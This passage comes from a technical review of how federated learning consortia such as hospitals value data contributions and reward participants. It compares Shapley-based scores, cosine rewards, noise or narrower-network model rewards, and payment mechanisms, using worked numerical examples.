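The hospitals could reward each member for what its data achieve alone, which would give C half as much as A. Or they could use the leave-one-out score, which is what the group would lose without that member. A and B would then get 4 points each and C would get 14. This undervalues A and B, which score low only because each can replace the other. The group would lose 28 points if both left. The three scores also add up to only 22 of the 38 points, leaving 16 unassigned.

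Shapley's solution is to imagine the hospitals joining one at a time, note what each adds when it joins, and average over every possible order:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 4 | 14 |
| B, A, C | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| B, C, A | 4 | 20 | 14 |
| C, A, B | 24 | 4 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 4 | 24 | 10 |
| Average | 12.67 | 12.67 | 12.67 |

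All three hospitals have a Shapley value of 12.67 points, although C's data on their own are worth only half as much as A's. The overlap between A's and B's data lowers their values by exactly as much as having weaker data lowers C's.

If *v(S)* is the improvement from the data of a group *S*, the Shapley value of participant *i* among *N* participants is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{N-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

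The sum runs over every group that does not include *i*, from the empty group to all the others together. It is the only rule with all of these properties:

- The values add up to the total improvement.
- Two participants that add the same amount to every group get the same value.
- A participant that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- If the participants use the model for two purposes, the values for each purpose add up to the values for both.

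The third property matters most for free-riding, and some of the cheaper substitutes described below lack it.

The formula needs the value of every possible group, and *N* participants can form 2<sup>*N*</sup> groups, counting the empty one. Dividing the credit for one model would require training 1,023 models with ten participants and more than a million with twenty. *Rewarding the Heroes* (2026) puts the practical limit of exact calculation at about 20 participants, but few consortia would repeat a long training run even a hundred times.

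### Scoring each round's updates

Wang, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning*, avoid retraining by reusing the updates that participants send anyway. After each round, the coordinator averages the updates of every possible group, applies each average to the current model, and tests the result on validation data, which are records set aside for this purpose. The Shapley formula then divides the round's improvement among the participants. If *I<sub>t</sub>* is the set of participants in round *t* and *v<sub>t</sub>(S)* is the performance of the model after adding only the updates from *S*, participant *i* receives

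$$s_t(i) = \frac{1}{|I_t|}\sum_{S \subseteq I_t \setminus \{i\}} \binom{|I_t|-1}{|S|}^{-1}\bigl[v_t(S \cup \{i\}) - v_t(S)\bigr]$$

for that round, and its federated Shapley value is the sum over all rounds. If a round raises accuracy from 70% to 72%, its participants share 2 points between them. Ten participants and 25 rounds require 25,600 tests, but no additional training or communication.

The round-by-round shortcut appears to give almost the same ranking of participants as the true Shapley values. In *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026) compared the two on four sets of images, calculating the true values by training a separate model for every possible group of the nine participants. The rank correlation, which is 1 if both methods put the participants in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated, was between 0.97 and 1.00.

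Unlike the original Shapley value, the federated Shapley value depends on when a participant takes part. Accuracy rises quickly at first and slowly later, so there is more credit to divide in early rounds. Suppose two hospitals have identical data, but one joins only a round that raises accuracy from 10% to 60%, and the other joins only a round that raises it from 90% to 91%. The first will get far more credit.

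Wang and colleagues tried to correct this by rescaling the scores so that every round counted equally. The rescaled scores were better for identifying participants with mislabelled data, but they no longer added up to the total improvement.

A participant that the coordinator does not select for a round also gets no credit for that round, however good its data are. *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning* (2021) argues that this can make the scores unfair. *DPVS-Shapley* (2024) describes one remedy, ComFedSV, which estimates the missing scores from patterns in the known ones, much as a streaming service predicts how somebody would rate a film they have not seen. The problem mainly affects large federations of phones. In a consortium like MELLODDY, where all ten companies took part in every step, only a company that joined late would be at a disadvantage.

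Wang and colleagues tested their scores with 100 participants, ten of whom the coordinator selected in each round. In one test they gave 20 participants some wrong labels, and in another they had 30% of participants try to plant a hidden error in the model. When participants had different data, the Shapley scores were better than leave-one-out scores at identifying those with wrong labels, and also at identifying those who tried to plant the error. When participants had similar data, the two methods were about equally good at identifying those with wrong labels.

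They also repeated the training without the lowest-scoring participants, to test whether the scores identified who was useful. On handwritten digits, when participants had similar data, dropping them by Shapley score harmed the model less than dropping them by leave-one-out score or at random. When participants had different data, leave-one-out did better if only a few were dropped. They suspect the Shapley scores favoured participants whom the coordinator had selected throughout training. Neither method worked as well on photographs, where there was less redundant data to discard.

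### Faster approximations

Larger federations cannot test every group each round, so they estimate the Shapley value from a sample. The simplest method averages each participant's contribution over randomly chosen orders of joining. Wang and colleagues give a formula for the number of tests this takes. A coordinator with 20 participants needs about 24,000 tests per round, instead of over a million, to be 90% sure that every estimate is off by no more than 10 percentage points of model accuracy. With ten participants it needs about 10,600, roughly ten times the 1,024 that give the exact answer. A consortium of ten drug companies or hospitals is therefore better off with the exact round-by-round calculation.

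When there are very many participants, Wang and colleagues suggest group testing, which estimates the differences between participants from how well randomly chosen groups of them perform. The number of tests grows more slowly than the number of participants.

*Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (Pejo, 2026) calls GTG-Shapley the state of the art. To save computation, GTG-Shapley skips rounds in which the model barely improved, samples orders so that every participant appears equally often near the front, where contributions are largest, and stops following an order once the remaining participants would add almost nothing. *Rewarding the Heroes* argues that sampling is still too slow for use during training, because controlling the random error can take thousands of tests, and proposes working from gradients instead. Other papers, such as *Efficient Data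 Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025), continue to improve the sampling.

Researchers judge all these methods by how closely they match the Shapley value, but *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) points out that no measure of true contribution is universally accepted. Even a close approximation can only be as fair as the Shapley value and the test data used to calculate it.

### Cosine scores and sparser updates

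Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning*, do without test data altogether. They score an update by how closely its direction matches that of the combined update. The measure is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\psi_i = \cos(u_i, u) = \frac{u_i \cdot u}{\lVert u_i \rVert\,\lVert u \rVert},$$

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is the participant's update and *u* the combined one. The score is 1 if both point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed.

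Xu and colleagues start from a Shapley value in which a group's worth is the cosine between its update and the update from all participants together. Calculating this value again requires evaluating 2<sup>*N*</sup> groups, so they approximate it with the single cosine above and prove a bound on the error.

Suppose a model has two parameters, and the coordinator has scaled all updates to the same length. Hospitals A and B, which have similar patients, both send (1, 0), and hospital C sends (0, 1), so the combined update is (2, 1). A and B each score 2/√5 = 0.89, and C scores 1/√5 = 0.45.

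The coordinator smooths the scores over the rounds and scales them so that they add up to 1. Here that gives A and B 0.4 each and C 0.2. It then rewards participants with different versions of the combined update. The highest scorer receives all of it. Participant *i*, with a smoothed score of *r<sub>i</sub>*, receives only a fraction

$$\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}$$

of its entries, those with the largest values, and the coordinator sets the rest to zero. The setting β controls how generous the rule is to low scorers. If β is 1, C receives 52% of the entries, and if β is 2, it receives 57%. As β grows without limit, everyone gets the full update, as in standard federated averaging.

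Xu and colleagues illustrate this with five participants who each have 600 images of handwritten digits. They mislabelled 20%, 40% and 60% of the images held by the first three participants. On average, these three received updates with 35%, 68% and 83% of the entries missing, while the two with correct labels lost less than 4%. The worse a participant's labels were, the further its final model was from the coordinator's.

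### Accuracy and fairness of the cosine method

The main experiments used four datasets: handwritten digits, small photographs of ten kinds of object, and two collections of film reviews. Some participants had similar data, some had very different amounts, and in the hardest version the first participant had images of only one kind and the last had all ten. Xu and colleagues compared their method with training alone, FedAvg, and six other ways of sharing updates, including one that set rewards by a Shapley value calculated on validation data. These are the average accuracies of the participants' models, in percent:

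| Task and split | Alone | FedAvg | Shapley on validation data | Cosine method, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, similar data | 91 | 93 | 94 | 96 |
| Digits, one to ten kinds each | 53 | 53 | 53 | 74 |
| Photographs, similar data | 46 | 48 | 49 | 61 |
| Photographs, one to ten kinds each | 31 | 32 | 31 | 35 |
| Film reviews, unequal amounts | 47 | 51 | 56 | 62 |
| Sentences from reviews, unequal amounts | 31 | 33 | 33 | 35 |

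Scoring contributions with this method took at most 0.4 times the training time, compared with up to 141 times for computing the Shapley value on validation data.

The comparison with FedAvg is doubtful, however. FedAvg gives every participant the same model, so their average and best accuracy on one test set should be equal, but Xu and colleagues report an average of 53% and a best of 93% for digits split by class.

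Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar (2025), in *Aequa*, reran the cosine method on the ten kinds of photograph with similar data. Its accuracy was again 61%, but FedAvg reached 90%. With 100 kinds of photograph, the figures were 35% and 66%. They used a larger network and were promoting a rival method, but the gap is too wide to ignore. The cosine method may do worse because participants who receive different updates end up with different models, so they compute their next updates from different starting points. A reward scheme that lowers accuracy by 30 points would leave many participants worse off than tolerating free-riders would.

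Xu and colleagues measured fairness by the correlation between the accuracy each participant could reach alone and the accuracy of the model it received. Their method scored between 0.84 and 1.00 with β at 1, while FedAvg ranged from −0.46 to 0.99. But a method scores well on this measure by rewarding participants for what their data achieve alone. In the three-hospital example, a scheme would get a perfect score by giving C the worst model, although all three hospitals have the same Shapley value.

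The cosine score has the same bias. A and B score twice as much as C because they agree with each other. Their overlap raises their cosine scores, although it lowers their Shapley values. The calculation with all 2<sup>*N*</sup> groups does not help, since it gives A and B about 0.40 each and C 0.20.

The coordinator also uses the scores as weights when it combines the next updates. If each hospital's update kept the same direction, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 would pull the combined update towards A and B, and C's cosine would fall from 0.45 to 0.24. Real updates change direction during training, which can correct such errors. In one experiment with three participants, the one with the most varied images started with a low score but soon overtook the others.

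A free-rider could exploit this rule by replaying the last combined update, (2, 1). As long as the others' updates keep the same direction, its cosine is exactly 1, higher than any honest hospital's, and it receives the full update every round, while C gets about half. Xu and colleagues assume that all participants are honest and leave adversaries for future work.

### Weakening models with noise or narrower networks

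Accuracy shaping needs a practical way to give a participant a model of a chosen quality. Sending sparser updates is one option, and adding noise is another. In *Collaborative Machine Learning with Incentive-Aware Model Rewards* (Sim, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a separate model is trained for each participant on the pooled data with random noise added. More noise makes the model less useful, so the coordinator adjusts the amount until the model is worth what the participant has earned.

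Better models can be a more suitable reward than money because hospitals mainly want better predictions, there may be no income to share, and participants with valuable data may not be able to afford a fee. Models are also easy to copy, so the rewards need not add up to the value of the joint model. The three hospitals with Shapley values of 12.67 could each receive the full 38-point model.

When the Shapley values differ, the participant with the highest value could receive the full model and the others proportionally weaker ones. This can break individual rationality. Suppose two hospitals hold identical data worth 20 points, and a third holds unrelated data worth 25. Their Shapley values are 10, 10 and 25. If the third gets the full 45-point model, the other two get 45 × 10/25 = 18 points each, less than the 20 each could have had alone. Sim and colleagues include an adjustable setting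 that trades off goals such as proportionality and individual rationality.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) changes how contributions are measured by counting proportional improvements instead of absolute ones. Suppose one participant raises a group's value from 10 points to 20, and another raises a different group's value from 30 to 42. The ordinary Shapley value rewards the second participant more because it added more points, while the ratio-based version rewards the first more because it doubled its group's value and the second achieved only a 40% increase.

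The noise method requires a trusted party to collect everybody's data, which federated learning is meant to avoid. Aequa leaves the data with the participants and varies the size of the network instead. It uses a slimmable network, which still works, though less accurately, with part of every layer removed. To make this possible, participants train both the full network and a randomly chosen narrower version at every step. After training, the coordinator gives each participant a version whose width matches its contribution.

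The rule for choosing widths is designed to give everyone a similar gain in accuracy. If three hospitals could reach 60%, 70% and 80% alone and the best joint model reaches 90%, they would receive models that reach 70%, 80% and 90%, a gain of 10 percentage points each.

Tastan and colleagues tested Aequa on six datasets, each divided among participants in four ways. The full Aequa model was the most accurate in 17 of the 24 cases, and FedAvg's model was the most accurate in the other seven. With Aequa, the correlation between the accuracy participants reached by training alone and the accuracy of the models they received was at least 0.81 in every case. With the cosine method, it was close to zero or negative in several cases. In a separate test on handwriting from 3,597 people, Aequa took 31% longer per round than FedAvg and was 1.6 percentage points more accurate.

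These results remove the main objection to rewarding organisations with better models, which is that doing so ruins the joint model. But Tastan and colleagues also measured contributions by accuracy alone, so a hospital like C would still receive a weak model. Aequa can use other measures, including Shapley scores, but its rewards can be no fairer than the scores they are based on.

Participants also need the full network during training, so a free-rider could keep the copy from the last round. Aequa's main version therefore assumes that each participant trains inside a trusted execution environment, the sealed part of a computer described earlier, which stops the participant from extracting the model. Without such hardware, the coordinator can score updates as training proceeds and send low scorers a narrower network from the start.

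Rewards during training can also widen existing gaps between organisations. In *Fair yet Asymptotically Equal Collaborative Learning*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2023) observed a "rich get richer" effect that discourages organisations with fewer resources from taking part. They propose estimating contributions in an early phase, then rewarding participants by contribution while making the rewards more equal over time. For hospitals, this also means that patients at a small hospital do not permanently get worse predictions.

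### Choosing what to measure

A Shapley value calculated on validation data depends heavily on the choice of those data. Suppose hospital C specialises in a rare tumour, and its records raise the share of these tumours the model recognises from 20% to 90%. If ten of the 1,000 patients in the validation set have the tumour, C's data add 0.7 percentage points to overall accuracy. If half the patients have it, C's data add 35 points.

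Every participant would therefore like a validation set that resembles its own patients. Sim and colleagues give the example of two hospitals that want to predict diabetes, one mainly for women and the other for young people. The choice of validation set determines both what the model is good at and which hospital gets the larger reward, so a neutral coordinator might struggle to get them to agree.

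Their alternative is to measure how much the data reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, θ. The value of a group's data is the information gain,

$$v(S) = H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid D_S),$$

where *H* is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, before and after seeing the data. This requires no validation set, and distinctive data score well because they tell the model something the other data do not. However, it does not test whether the data are correct. In the simplest case, linear regression with a known amount of random error, the information gain depends only on the patients' characteristics and not on their recorded outcomes. A hospital could invent the outcomes and get full credit. Sim and colleagues assume honest participants, and say that accuracy would be the better measure if everyone could agree on validation data.

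Even if participants agree on the data, they may disagree about what makes a model good. Pejo scored simulated participants on four qualities of the joint model: accuracy, equal treatment of a protected group, stability when inputs contain random noise, and resistance to inputs designed to fool it. He used images, film reviews and a table of personal data, with four or 20 participants. The four sets of scores were uncorrelated. Some participants' data made the model more accurate but also less fair or easier to fool. A consortium that rewards only accuracy may therefore reward data that make the model worse in other ways.

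The method of combining updates also affects the scores. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) compared popular methods and found that the same participants received different shares of the credit depending on the method. A hospital's reward could therefore fall after a technical change to the training software, even if its data stayed the same.

### Duplicated and divided data

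The Shapley value handles overlap between different participants sensibly, but one organisation can exploit it by registering twice. Suppose hospital A enters the same records under a second name, A′. The joint model is no better, but there are now four participants. A and A′ each have a Shapley value of 7.67, so the hospital's total rises from 12.67 to 15.33. The whole increase comes from B, whose value falls from 12.67 to 9.67, while C gains slightly. The hospital gains because whichever of A, A′ and B joins first gets the credit for what A and B have in common, and the hospital now has two chances to join before B.

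Pejo cites earlier work in which participants split up their data to raise their rewards, which made the joint model worse for everyone. Under the cosine method, A also gains by entering twice, because the second entry moves the combined update from (2, 1) to (3, 1). This raises A's cosine from 0.89 to 0.95 and lowers C's from 0.45 to 0.32.

Identity checks prevent the simplest version of this trick. But if a hospital chain has real subsidiaries with overlapping records, the consortium would again have to check who owns the participants and count those with the same owner as one participant.

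### Inferring quality from totals

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, so the coordinator can no longer calculate Shapley or cosine scores. *Quality Inference in Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Pejó, Tótth and Biczók, 2020) showed that the summed updates can still reveal whose data are good if the participants change from round to round.

In an idealised case, simple algebra gives each participant's contribution. If A and B together improve the model by 30 units, A and C by 40, and B and C by 50, then A contributes 10, B 20 and C 30. Real training is noisier, and improvements shrink as the model gets better, so Pejó and colleagues used three rough rules. If a round improves the model more than the round before, everyone in it gains a point and everyone in the earlier round loses one. Everyone in a round that makes the model worse also loses a point.

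They tested the rules in groups of 5, 25 and 100 participants, with 2, 5 and 10 respectively taking part in each round. To create known differences in quality, they randomly replaced a different share of each participant's labels, ranging from all of the first participant's to none of the last's. After 100 rounds, the scores ranked the participants better than chance in all 12 combinations of group size, network and images. The ranking was less accurate in larger groups. Leave-one-out scores, which require individual updates, generally did better.

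Detection of free-riders was weaker. When one of the 25 participants was a free-rider who always sent an update of zero, its score was below the honest participants' average in three of four set-ups and no different from it in the fourth. When there were two free-riders, they scored slightly above the honest average in one set-up.

Pejó and colleagues regard the method as a privacy leak as well as a tool, since a hospital may not want others to know that its records are poor. The simplest protection is to have every organisation take part in every round, which is easy to do and which MELLODDY did. But the coordinator then has no rounds with different participants to compare, so the consortium loses information it could have used to reward contributions.

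### Letting participants do the scoring

When everyone takes part in every round, each participant still knows its own update, which the coordinator does not. Hospital A can subtract its update from the new joint model to see how the others would have done without it, and add it to the old model to see what it achieves alone. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues use both results in a score called Fair-Private. In the example, the group loses 4 points if A leaves, and A adds 20 alone, so its average is 12. B's average is also 12, and so is C's, from 14 and 10. Scaling these averages up to the total of 38 gives each participant 12.67, the same as its Shapley value.

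The match was good in experiments with nine participants, though it is not always exact. The table shows the rank correlation between several scores and a round-by-round Shapley value. In a second proposal, the Everybody-Else score, participants assess one another.

| Images | Leave-one-out | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
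| Brain scans | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.08 |
| Tissue samples | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Photographs of 10 kinds | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

Cosine scores were almost unrelated to the Shapley ranking on three of the four datasets. The comparison may be unfair to Xu and colleagues, because the formula Jaramillo Velez and colleagues give compares whole models rather than updates. Still, a poor match is unsurprising given the bias towards agreement. The two new scores became less accurate as the group grew, but their correlations were still between 0.84 and 0.87 with 15 participants.

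A weakness of Fair-Private is that each hospital calculates its own score and reports it to the coordinator, which cannot check it. MELLODDY's designers faced the same problem when they considered letting companies score themselves.

The Everybody-Else score addresses this by using only reports from the other participants. B reports how much the model improves when the rest of the group joins B, and what the rest achieve without B. Both figures include A's contribution. C's reports do too, so A is the only hospital included in all of them. Averaging the reports gives an indirect measure of what A adds.

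This method gives substantial rewards to free-riders. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe a group in which A contributes nothing, B contributes 1 point and C contributes 2. The Everybody-Else scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25, so A gets a quarter of the total. They consider this a minor drawback given the method's resistance to manipulation.

This drawback is greater in larger groups. If ten participants' contributions simply add up, the formula gives a participant that contributes nothing 9.9% of the reward and one that supplies a fifth of the total 10.1%. The rewards are in the right order but nearly equal. A consortium could widen the gaps by subtracting the lowest score from every score, but the lowest scorer would then get nothing, even if it had contributed almost as much as the rest.

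Participants can still manipulate the result by understating what the others achieve. In the three-hospital example, each has an unscaled Everybody-Else score of 13. If A halves the figures it reports, B's and C's scores fall to 9.75. A's own score remains 13, but the coordinator scales the scores to share out a fixed total, so A's reward rises from 12.67 to 15.2 points. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest looking for suspicious reports or using the median instead of the average. The median would help among ten hospitals but is of little use among three, where each score is based on only two reports.

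Participants can also inflate their scores without making false reports. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes an attack that makes a participant's data seem more valuable than it is, and proposes a valuation method designed to make honesty the better choice.

All these scores also require a test set that every participant can use. Hospitals that diagnose the same disease might be able to assemble one, but this would have been difficult for MELLODDY's companies because their assays were confidential.

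*Privacy-preserving gradient-based fair federated learning* (2024) avoids both self-reporting and the common test set by calculating rewards from encrypted updates. The coordinator can then apply a rule like that of Xu and colleagues without reading anyone's update. However, encryption doesn't remove the bias in such a rule. A hospital with unusual patients could still receive a poor model because its update points in a different direction from the others'.

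## Payments and honest reporting

If participants reward one another with money, they can all keep the full joint model, and no hospital's patients get worse predictions because the hospital contributed little. The coordinator of a consortium usually owns nothing, so the participants have to provide the money themselves, whereas a company that trains a model on people's phones owns the result and can pay the phones' owners. Tang and Wong (2021), in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, proposed a payment rule for participants that needs no outside money.

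### Paying for the effect on others

In the earlier example of two hospitals, collecting a set of records cost 3 and the set was worth 2 to each hospital, so neither collected. Suppose each hospital pays the other 2 for every set the other collects. A hospital that collects gains 2 from the better model and 2 from the payment, and spends 3, so it is better off by 1 whatever the other does. Both collect, the payments cancel, and each ends up with 1 instead of 0. The payment equals the benefit that one hospital's records bring to the other, so each hospital has a reason to take that benefit into account.

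However, only hospital A knows what B's records are worth to A. If A reports 1.5 instead of 2, B will still collect the records, and A will pay less.

### Tang and Wong's rule

In Tang and Wong's model, each organisation has a fixed set of data and chooses how much computing power to use. The consortium has a deadline, and each round lasts until the slowest organisation has finished. An organisation that saves money on servers therefore reduces the number of rounds for everyone. Organisation *n* has the payoff

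$$V_n = U_n(r) - C_n(r) + m_n,$$

where *r* is the number of rounds, *U<sub>n</sub>* is what the improvement in the model is worth to the organisation, *C<sub>n</sub>* is its cost for servers, electricity and communication, and *m<sub>n</sub>* is the payment it receives. If *m<sub>n</sub>* is negative, the organisation pays.

Each organisation sends the coordinator two numbers: how many rounds it wants, and a price, π<sub>n</sub>. The coordinator takes the average of the requests as the number of rounds and tells each organisation how much computing power this requires. The payment depends on the prices of the next two organisations in a circle:

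$$m_n = r\,(\pi_{n+1} - \pi_{n+2}).$$

Each price is added to one organisation's payment and subtracted from another's, so the payments always add up to zero, a property called budget balance. With three or more organisations, no organisation's own price affects its payment. If there are only two, Tang and Wong add a fictitious third with no costs or benefits.

Suppose hospital A's benefit from *r* rounds, after its own costs, is 2.4*r* − 0.01*r*² thousand dollars, and hospital B's is 0.8*r* − 0.01*r*². A would like 120 rounds and B only 40. Without payments, B uses just enough computing power for 40 rounds, and A has to wait for it. Their combined benefit is highest at 80 rounds. If the prices make A pay B $800 per round, each hospital's payoff becomes 1.6*r* − 0.01*r*², which is highest at 80, so both request 80.

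The same logic works for any number of organisations. Let *t<sub>n</sub>* be the payment per round to organisation *n*. If everyone is content with the number of rounds, one more round must bring each organisation nothing:

$$U_n'(r) - C_n'(r) + t_n = 0 \quad \text{for every } n.$$

Adding these equations removes the payments, because they sum to zero. One more round would then add nothing to the group's total benefit either, which is the condition for maximising it. At any other prices, some organisations would want more rounds and others fewer, so they would keep changing their requests.

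Tang and Wong state that every equilibrium of their rule gives the best total, but they overlook in their proof that requests cannot fall below zero. Suppose all prices are zero, hospital A requests 360 rounds, and B and the fictitious organisation request none. The average is 120, which is what A wants. B loses 48 but cannot lower its request further, and changing its own price would not affect its payment. Nobody can gain by acting alone, so this is also an equilibrium.

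The organisations would find the prices by repeatedly exchanging messages. When one organisation requests more rounds than its neighbour, the next prices make rounds more expensive for it and cheaper for the neighbour. Tang and Wong prove that this procedure reaches the good equilibrium if everyone follows it.

In a simulation, ten organisations each had 600 images of handwritten digits and 60 seconds to train. When all ten valued the model equally, the payments fell to zero. When five valued it four times as highly as the others, those five paid the rest to use more computing power. The procedure needed about 31% fewer exchanges than a standard method with ten organisations, and 88% fewer with 20.

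The rule rewards fast computing, which a coordinator can time. The model assumes that every participant really trains, but one that sends a fake update needs hardly any computing power and will always finish on time.

### Settlement on a blockchain

Competitors may not trust any coordinator to handle their money. *A Blockchain-Empowered Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Tang, Peng and Wong, 2024) replaces the coordinator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and that no single participant controls. The contract collects the requests and prices, checks whether they have settled, and calculates who pays whom.

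In this version, the organisations agree on a payment per round and settle after training, based on how many rounds they completed. This gives them a reason to keep to the agreement. If hospital B slows down after agreeing to 80 rounds and the group completes only 70, B's payoff falls from 64 to 63.

Each transfer on a blockchain costs a fee, so the contract is also designed to keep the number of transfers small. Finding the smallest number is computationally hard, but Tang and colleagues use an approximate method that never needs more than twice the minimum. In simulations, it needed up to 21.6% fewer transfers than working through the organisations in order.

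The rule reached the best possible total benefit in simulations. It did better than training without payments, especially when some organisations valued the model much more than others, though the size of this gain is shown only in charts. In a test system built on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, ten organisations took 1.11 hours to agree, which is short compared with the one to ten days that federated training typically takes.

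Everyone sees the messages, which is a drawback for competitors. An organisation's final payment per round equals what another round would be worth to it after costs, so rivals can infer how much it values the model.

### When participants understate their benefits

The procedure for finding the prices doesn't stop an organisation from responding as if the model were worth less to it. Suppose B acts as though its benefit were 0.4 per round instead of 0.8. The procedure then settles at 70 rounds and a payment of 1.0 per round:

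| Arrangement | Rounds | A's payoff | B's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No payments | 40 | 80 | 16 | 96 |
| Payments, both honest | 80 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| Payments, B understates its benefit | 70 | 49 | 77 | 126 |

B gains 13 by pretending and A loses 15. The group loses little, but A might well refuse to take part again.

Even when both are honest, A does worse than it would without payments, because it now pays for all 80 rounds, including the 40 that B would have done anyway. Tang and Wong guarantee only that nobody ends up worse off than with no model at all. This is weaker than individual rationality as defined earlier, which compares joining with training alone.

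### FACT

Bornstein and colleagues designed FACT to stop participants from lying about their costs. In their model, a participant wants to minimise the sum of its model's error and the cost of its data. If it trains alone on *m* records that cost *c* each, this sum, its loss, is

$$\ell(m) = \frac{q}{m} + cm, \qquad \text{which is lowest at} \qquad m^* = \sqrt{q/c}.$$

Here *q* reflects the amount of random variation in training. If *q* is 10,000 and *c* is 1, a hospital that trains alone uses 100 records and has a loss of 100 + 100 = 200. In a federation, the error depends on the hospitals' combined records, so each hospital has an incentive to use fewer.

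FACT's first tool is a penalty that rises with the square of the distance from a target number of records. The coordinator sets the target above the number the hospital would use alone, by just enough to offset its incentive to use fewer, so the hospital uses 100. But the coordinator calculates this slightly higher target from the cost the hospital reports, so a hospital that claims a cost of 4 instead of 1 would get a target of about 50.

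To prevent this, FACT adds a fee and a contest. Before training, each hospital pays a fee equal to what it gains by joining, minus any penalty. Suppose three hospitals with roughly equal costs each use 100 records. Their error falls from 100 to 33, so each gains 67. If the penalty is harsh, a hospital that keeps to 100 records pays almost none of it, so its fee is about 67.

After training, the coordinator puts the hospitals into random groups of three. In each group, the hospital whose reported cost lies between the other two wins three times the average fee, calculated without its own fee. With only three hospitals, the winner receives the other two hospitals' fees, 133 in total, and the coordinator keeps the winner's fee. The winner ends up with a loss of 67, while the other two each have a loss of 200, the same as if they had trained alone.

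A hospital's reported cost affects only its chance of winning. If a share *F* of the other participants have lower costs than the one it reports, that chance is

$$2F(1-F),$$

which is highest, at 50%, when the reported cost is the median. Bornstein and colleagues assume that participants know nothing about one another's costs, and that each therefore treats its own cost as the median. Reporting the truth is then its best strategy.

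This assumption is doubtful for organisations that know their field. A hospital that knows it has higher costs than 90% of the others has an 18% chance of winning if it reports its true costs and 50% if it reports the median. The participants also cannot all be right to expect a 50% chance, because only one in three wins.

FACT was tested with 16 participants on two standard sets of images. Compared with training alone, average loss was up to three times lower for photographs and up to four times lower for handwritten digits. In a third experiment, ten simulated hospitals trained a model to diagnose skin cancer, and their loss fell by nearly 66%. Participants always did best by reporting their true costs. But the experiments do not test the doubtful assumption, because the simulated contest drew the other participants' costs from a distribution centred on each participant's own true cost,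 which put every participant at the median.

FACT also leaves the hospitals no better off than free-riding would. If the three hospitals free-rode and split the work equally, each would use 33 records and have a loss of 133. Under FACT, their average loss is 156, or 133 if the coordinator returns the fee it keeps. They would do best with about 58 records each, for a loss of 115. As with accuracy shaping, the benefit of the extra data is a better model.

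Bornstein and colleagues acknowledge that FACT assumes an honest coordinator and participants who do not collude. It also assumes that all participants' data have the same statistical make-up, and that the coordinator knows how many records each one used. FACT makes it harder to lie about costs, but it would reward participants for overstating their data if the coordinator could not check the number of records. For example, if a hospital used 100 records but claimed 200, its combined penalty and fee would fall from 67 to 25.

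### Payments based on the Shapley value

A consortium may care more about fairness than about the total benefit. Murhekar, Song and colleagues (2025), in *You Get What You Give*, aim for reciprocal fairness, which means that each participant's benefit equals its contribution as measured by the Shapley value. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is what the joint model is worth to participant *i* and φ<sub>i</sub> is its Shapley value, the participant receives

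$$p_i = \varphi_i - a_i.$$

Each participant pays the difference between its gain from the model and its contribution, measured by its Shapley value, or receives the difference if its contribution is larger. Shapley values add up to the total benefit, so the total paid in equals the total paid out.

The rule can go wrong when participants' data differ. Suppose hospital A's records are worth 10 to A and 8 to hospital B, while B's records are worth 10 to B and nothing to A. With both sets, B's benefit is only 12, because both contain much of the same information useful to B's model. The total benefit is 18 with A's records alone, 10 with B's alone, and 22 with both. If A joins first, it adds 18 and B adds 4. If B joins first, it adds 10 and A adds 12. Averaging over the two orders gives Shapley values of 15 for A and 7 for B.

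B has to pay 5 for a model worth 12, which leaves it with 7. It would have had 10 by training alone. The rule gives A part of the credit for knowledge that B could have got from its own records, so B pays 5 for an improvement of 2.

In August 2026, Alkarmi and colleagues compared this rule with an externality rule that follows the same principle as Tang and Wong's. Under the externality rule, each participant pays for others' data, and the group reimburses the participant's costs. The price per data point equals what one more point would add to the participant's own model. Because each extra point adds less than the one before, this price is below the average value of the data, and the participant keeps the difference.

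Both rules provably leave everyone at least as well off as training alone when all participants have the same costs and find one another's data equally useful. When the data differ in usefulness, only the externality rule keeps this guarantee, provided that nobody's data harm anybody else's model and at least three participants benefit from each participant's data. The Shapley rule can leave someone worse off than training alone even when everyone's data help everyone else. The externality rule also gives the best total outcome and avoids the over-contribution described earlier.

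However, the externality rule is less fair than the Shapley rule, which always gives each participant exactly its Shapley value. In one numerical example with three participants, the externality rule gave one participant 1.39 times its Shapley value and another 0.80 times.

Alkarmi and colleagues also simulated three participants with 400 images of handwritten digits each. When data were cheap, the two rules gave similar results. When data cost ten times as much, the Shapley rule left some participants worse off than if they had left. It produced a slightly more accurate model than the externality rule, but lower total welfare.

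Some data make the joint model worse for others, for example when hospitals follow different clinical protocols. Under the externality rule, a participant whose data do more harm than good overall has to pay for the damage, so it does better by leaving. The Shapley rule can pay such a participant to stay if the others' data harm its model too. A consortium of very different organisations therefore has good reason to prefer the externality rule, although Alkarmi and colleagues leave a procedure for reaching its equilibrium to future work.

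### Buying the model instead of joining

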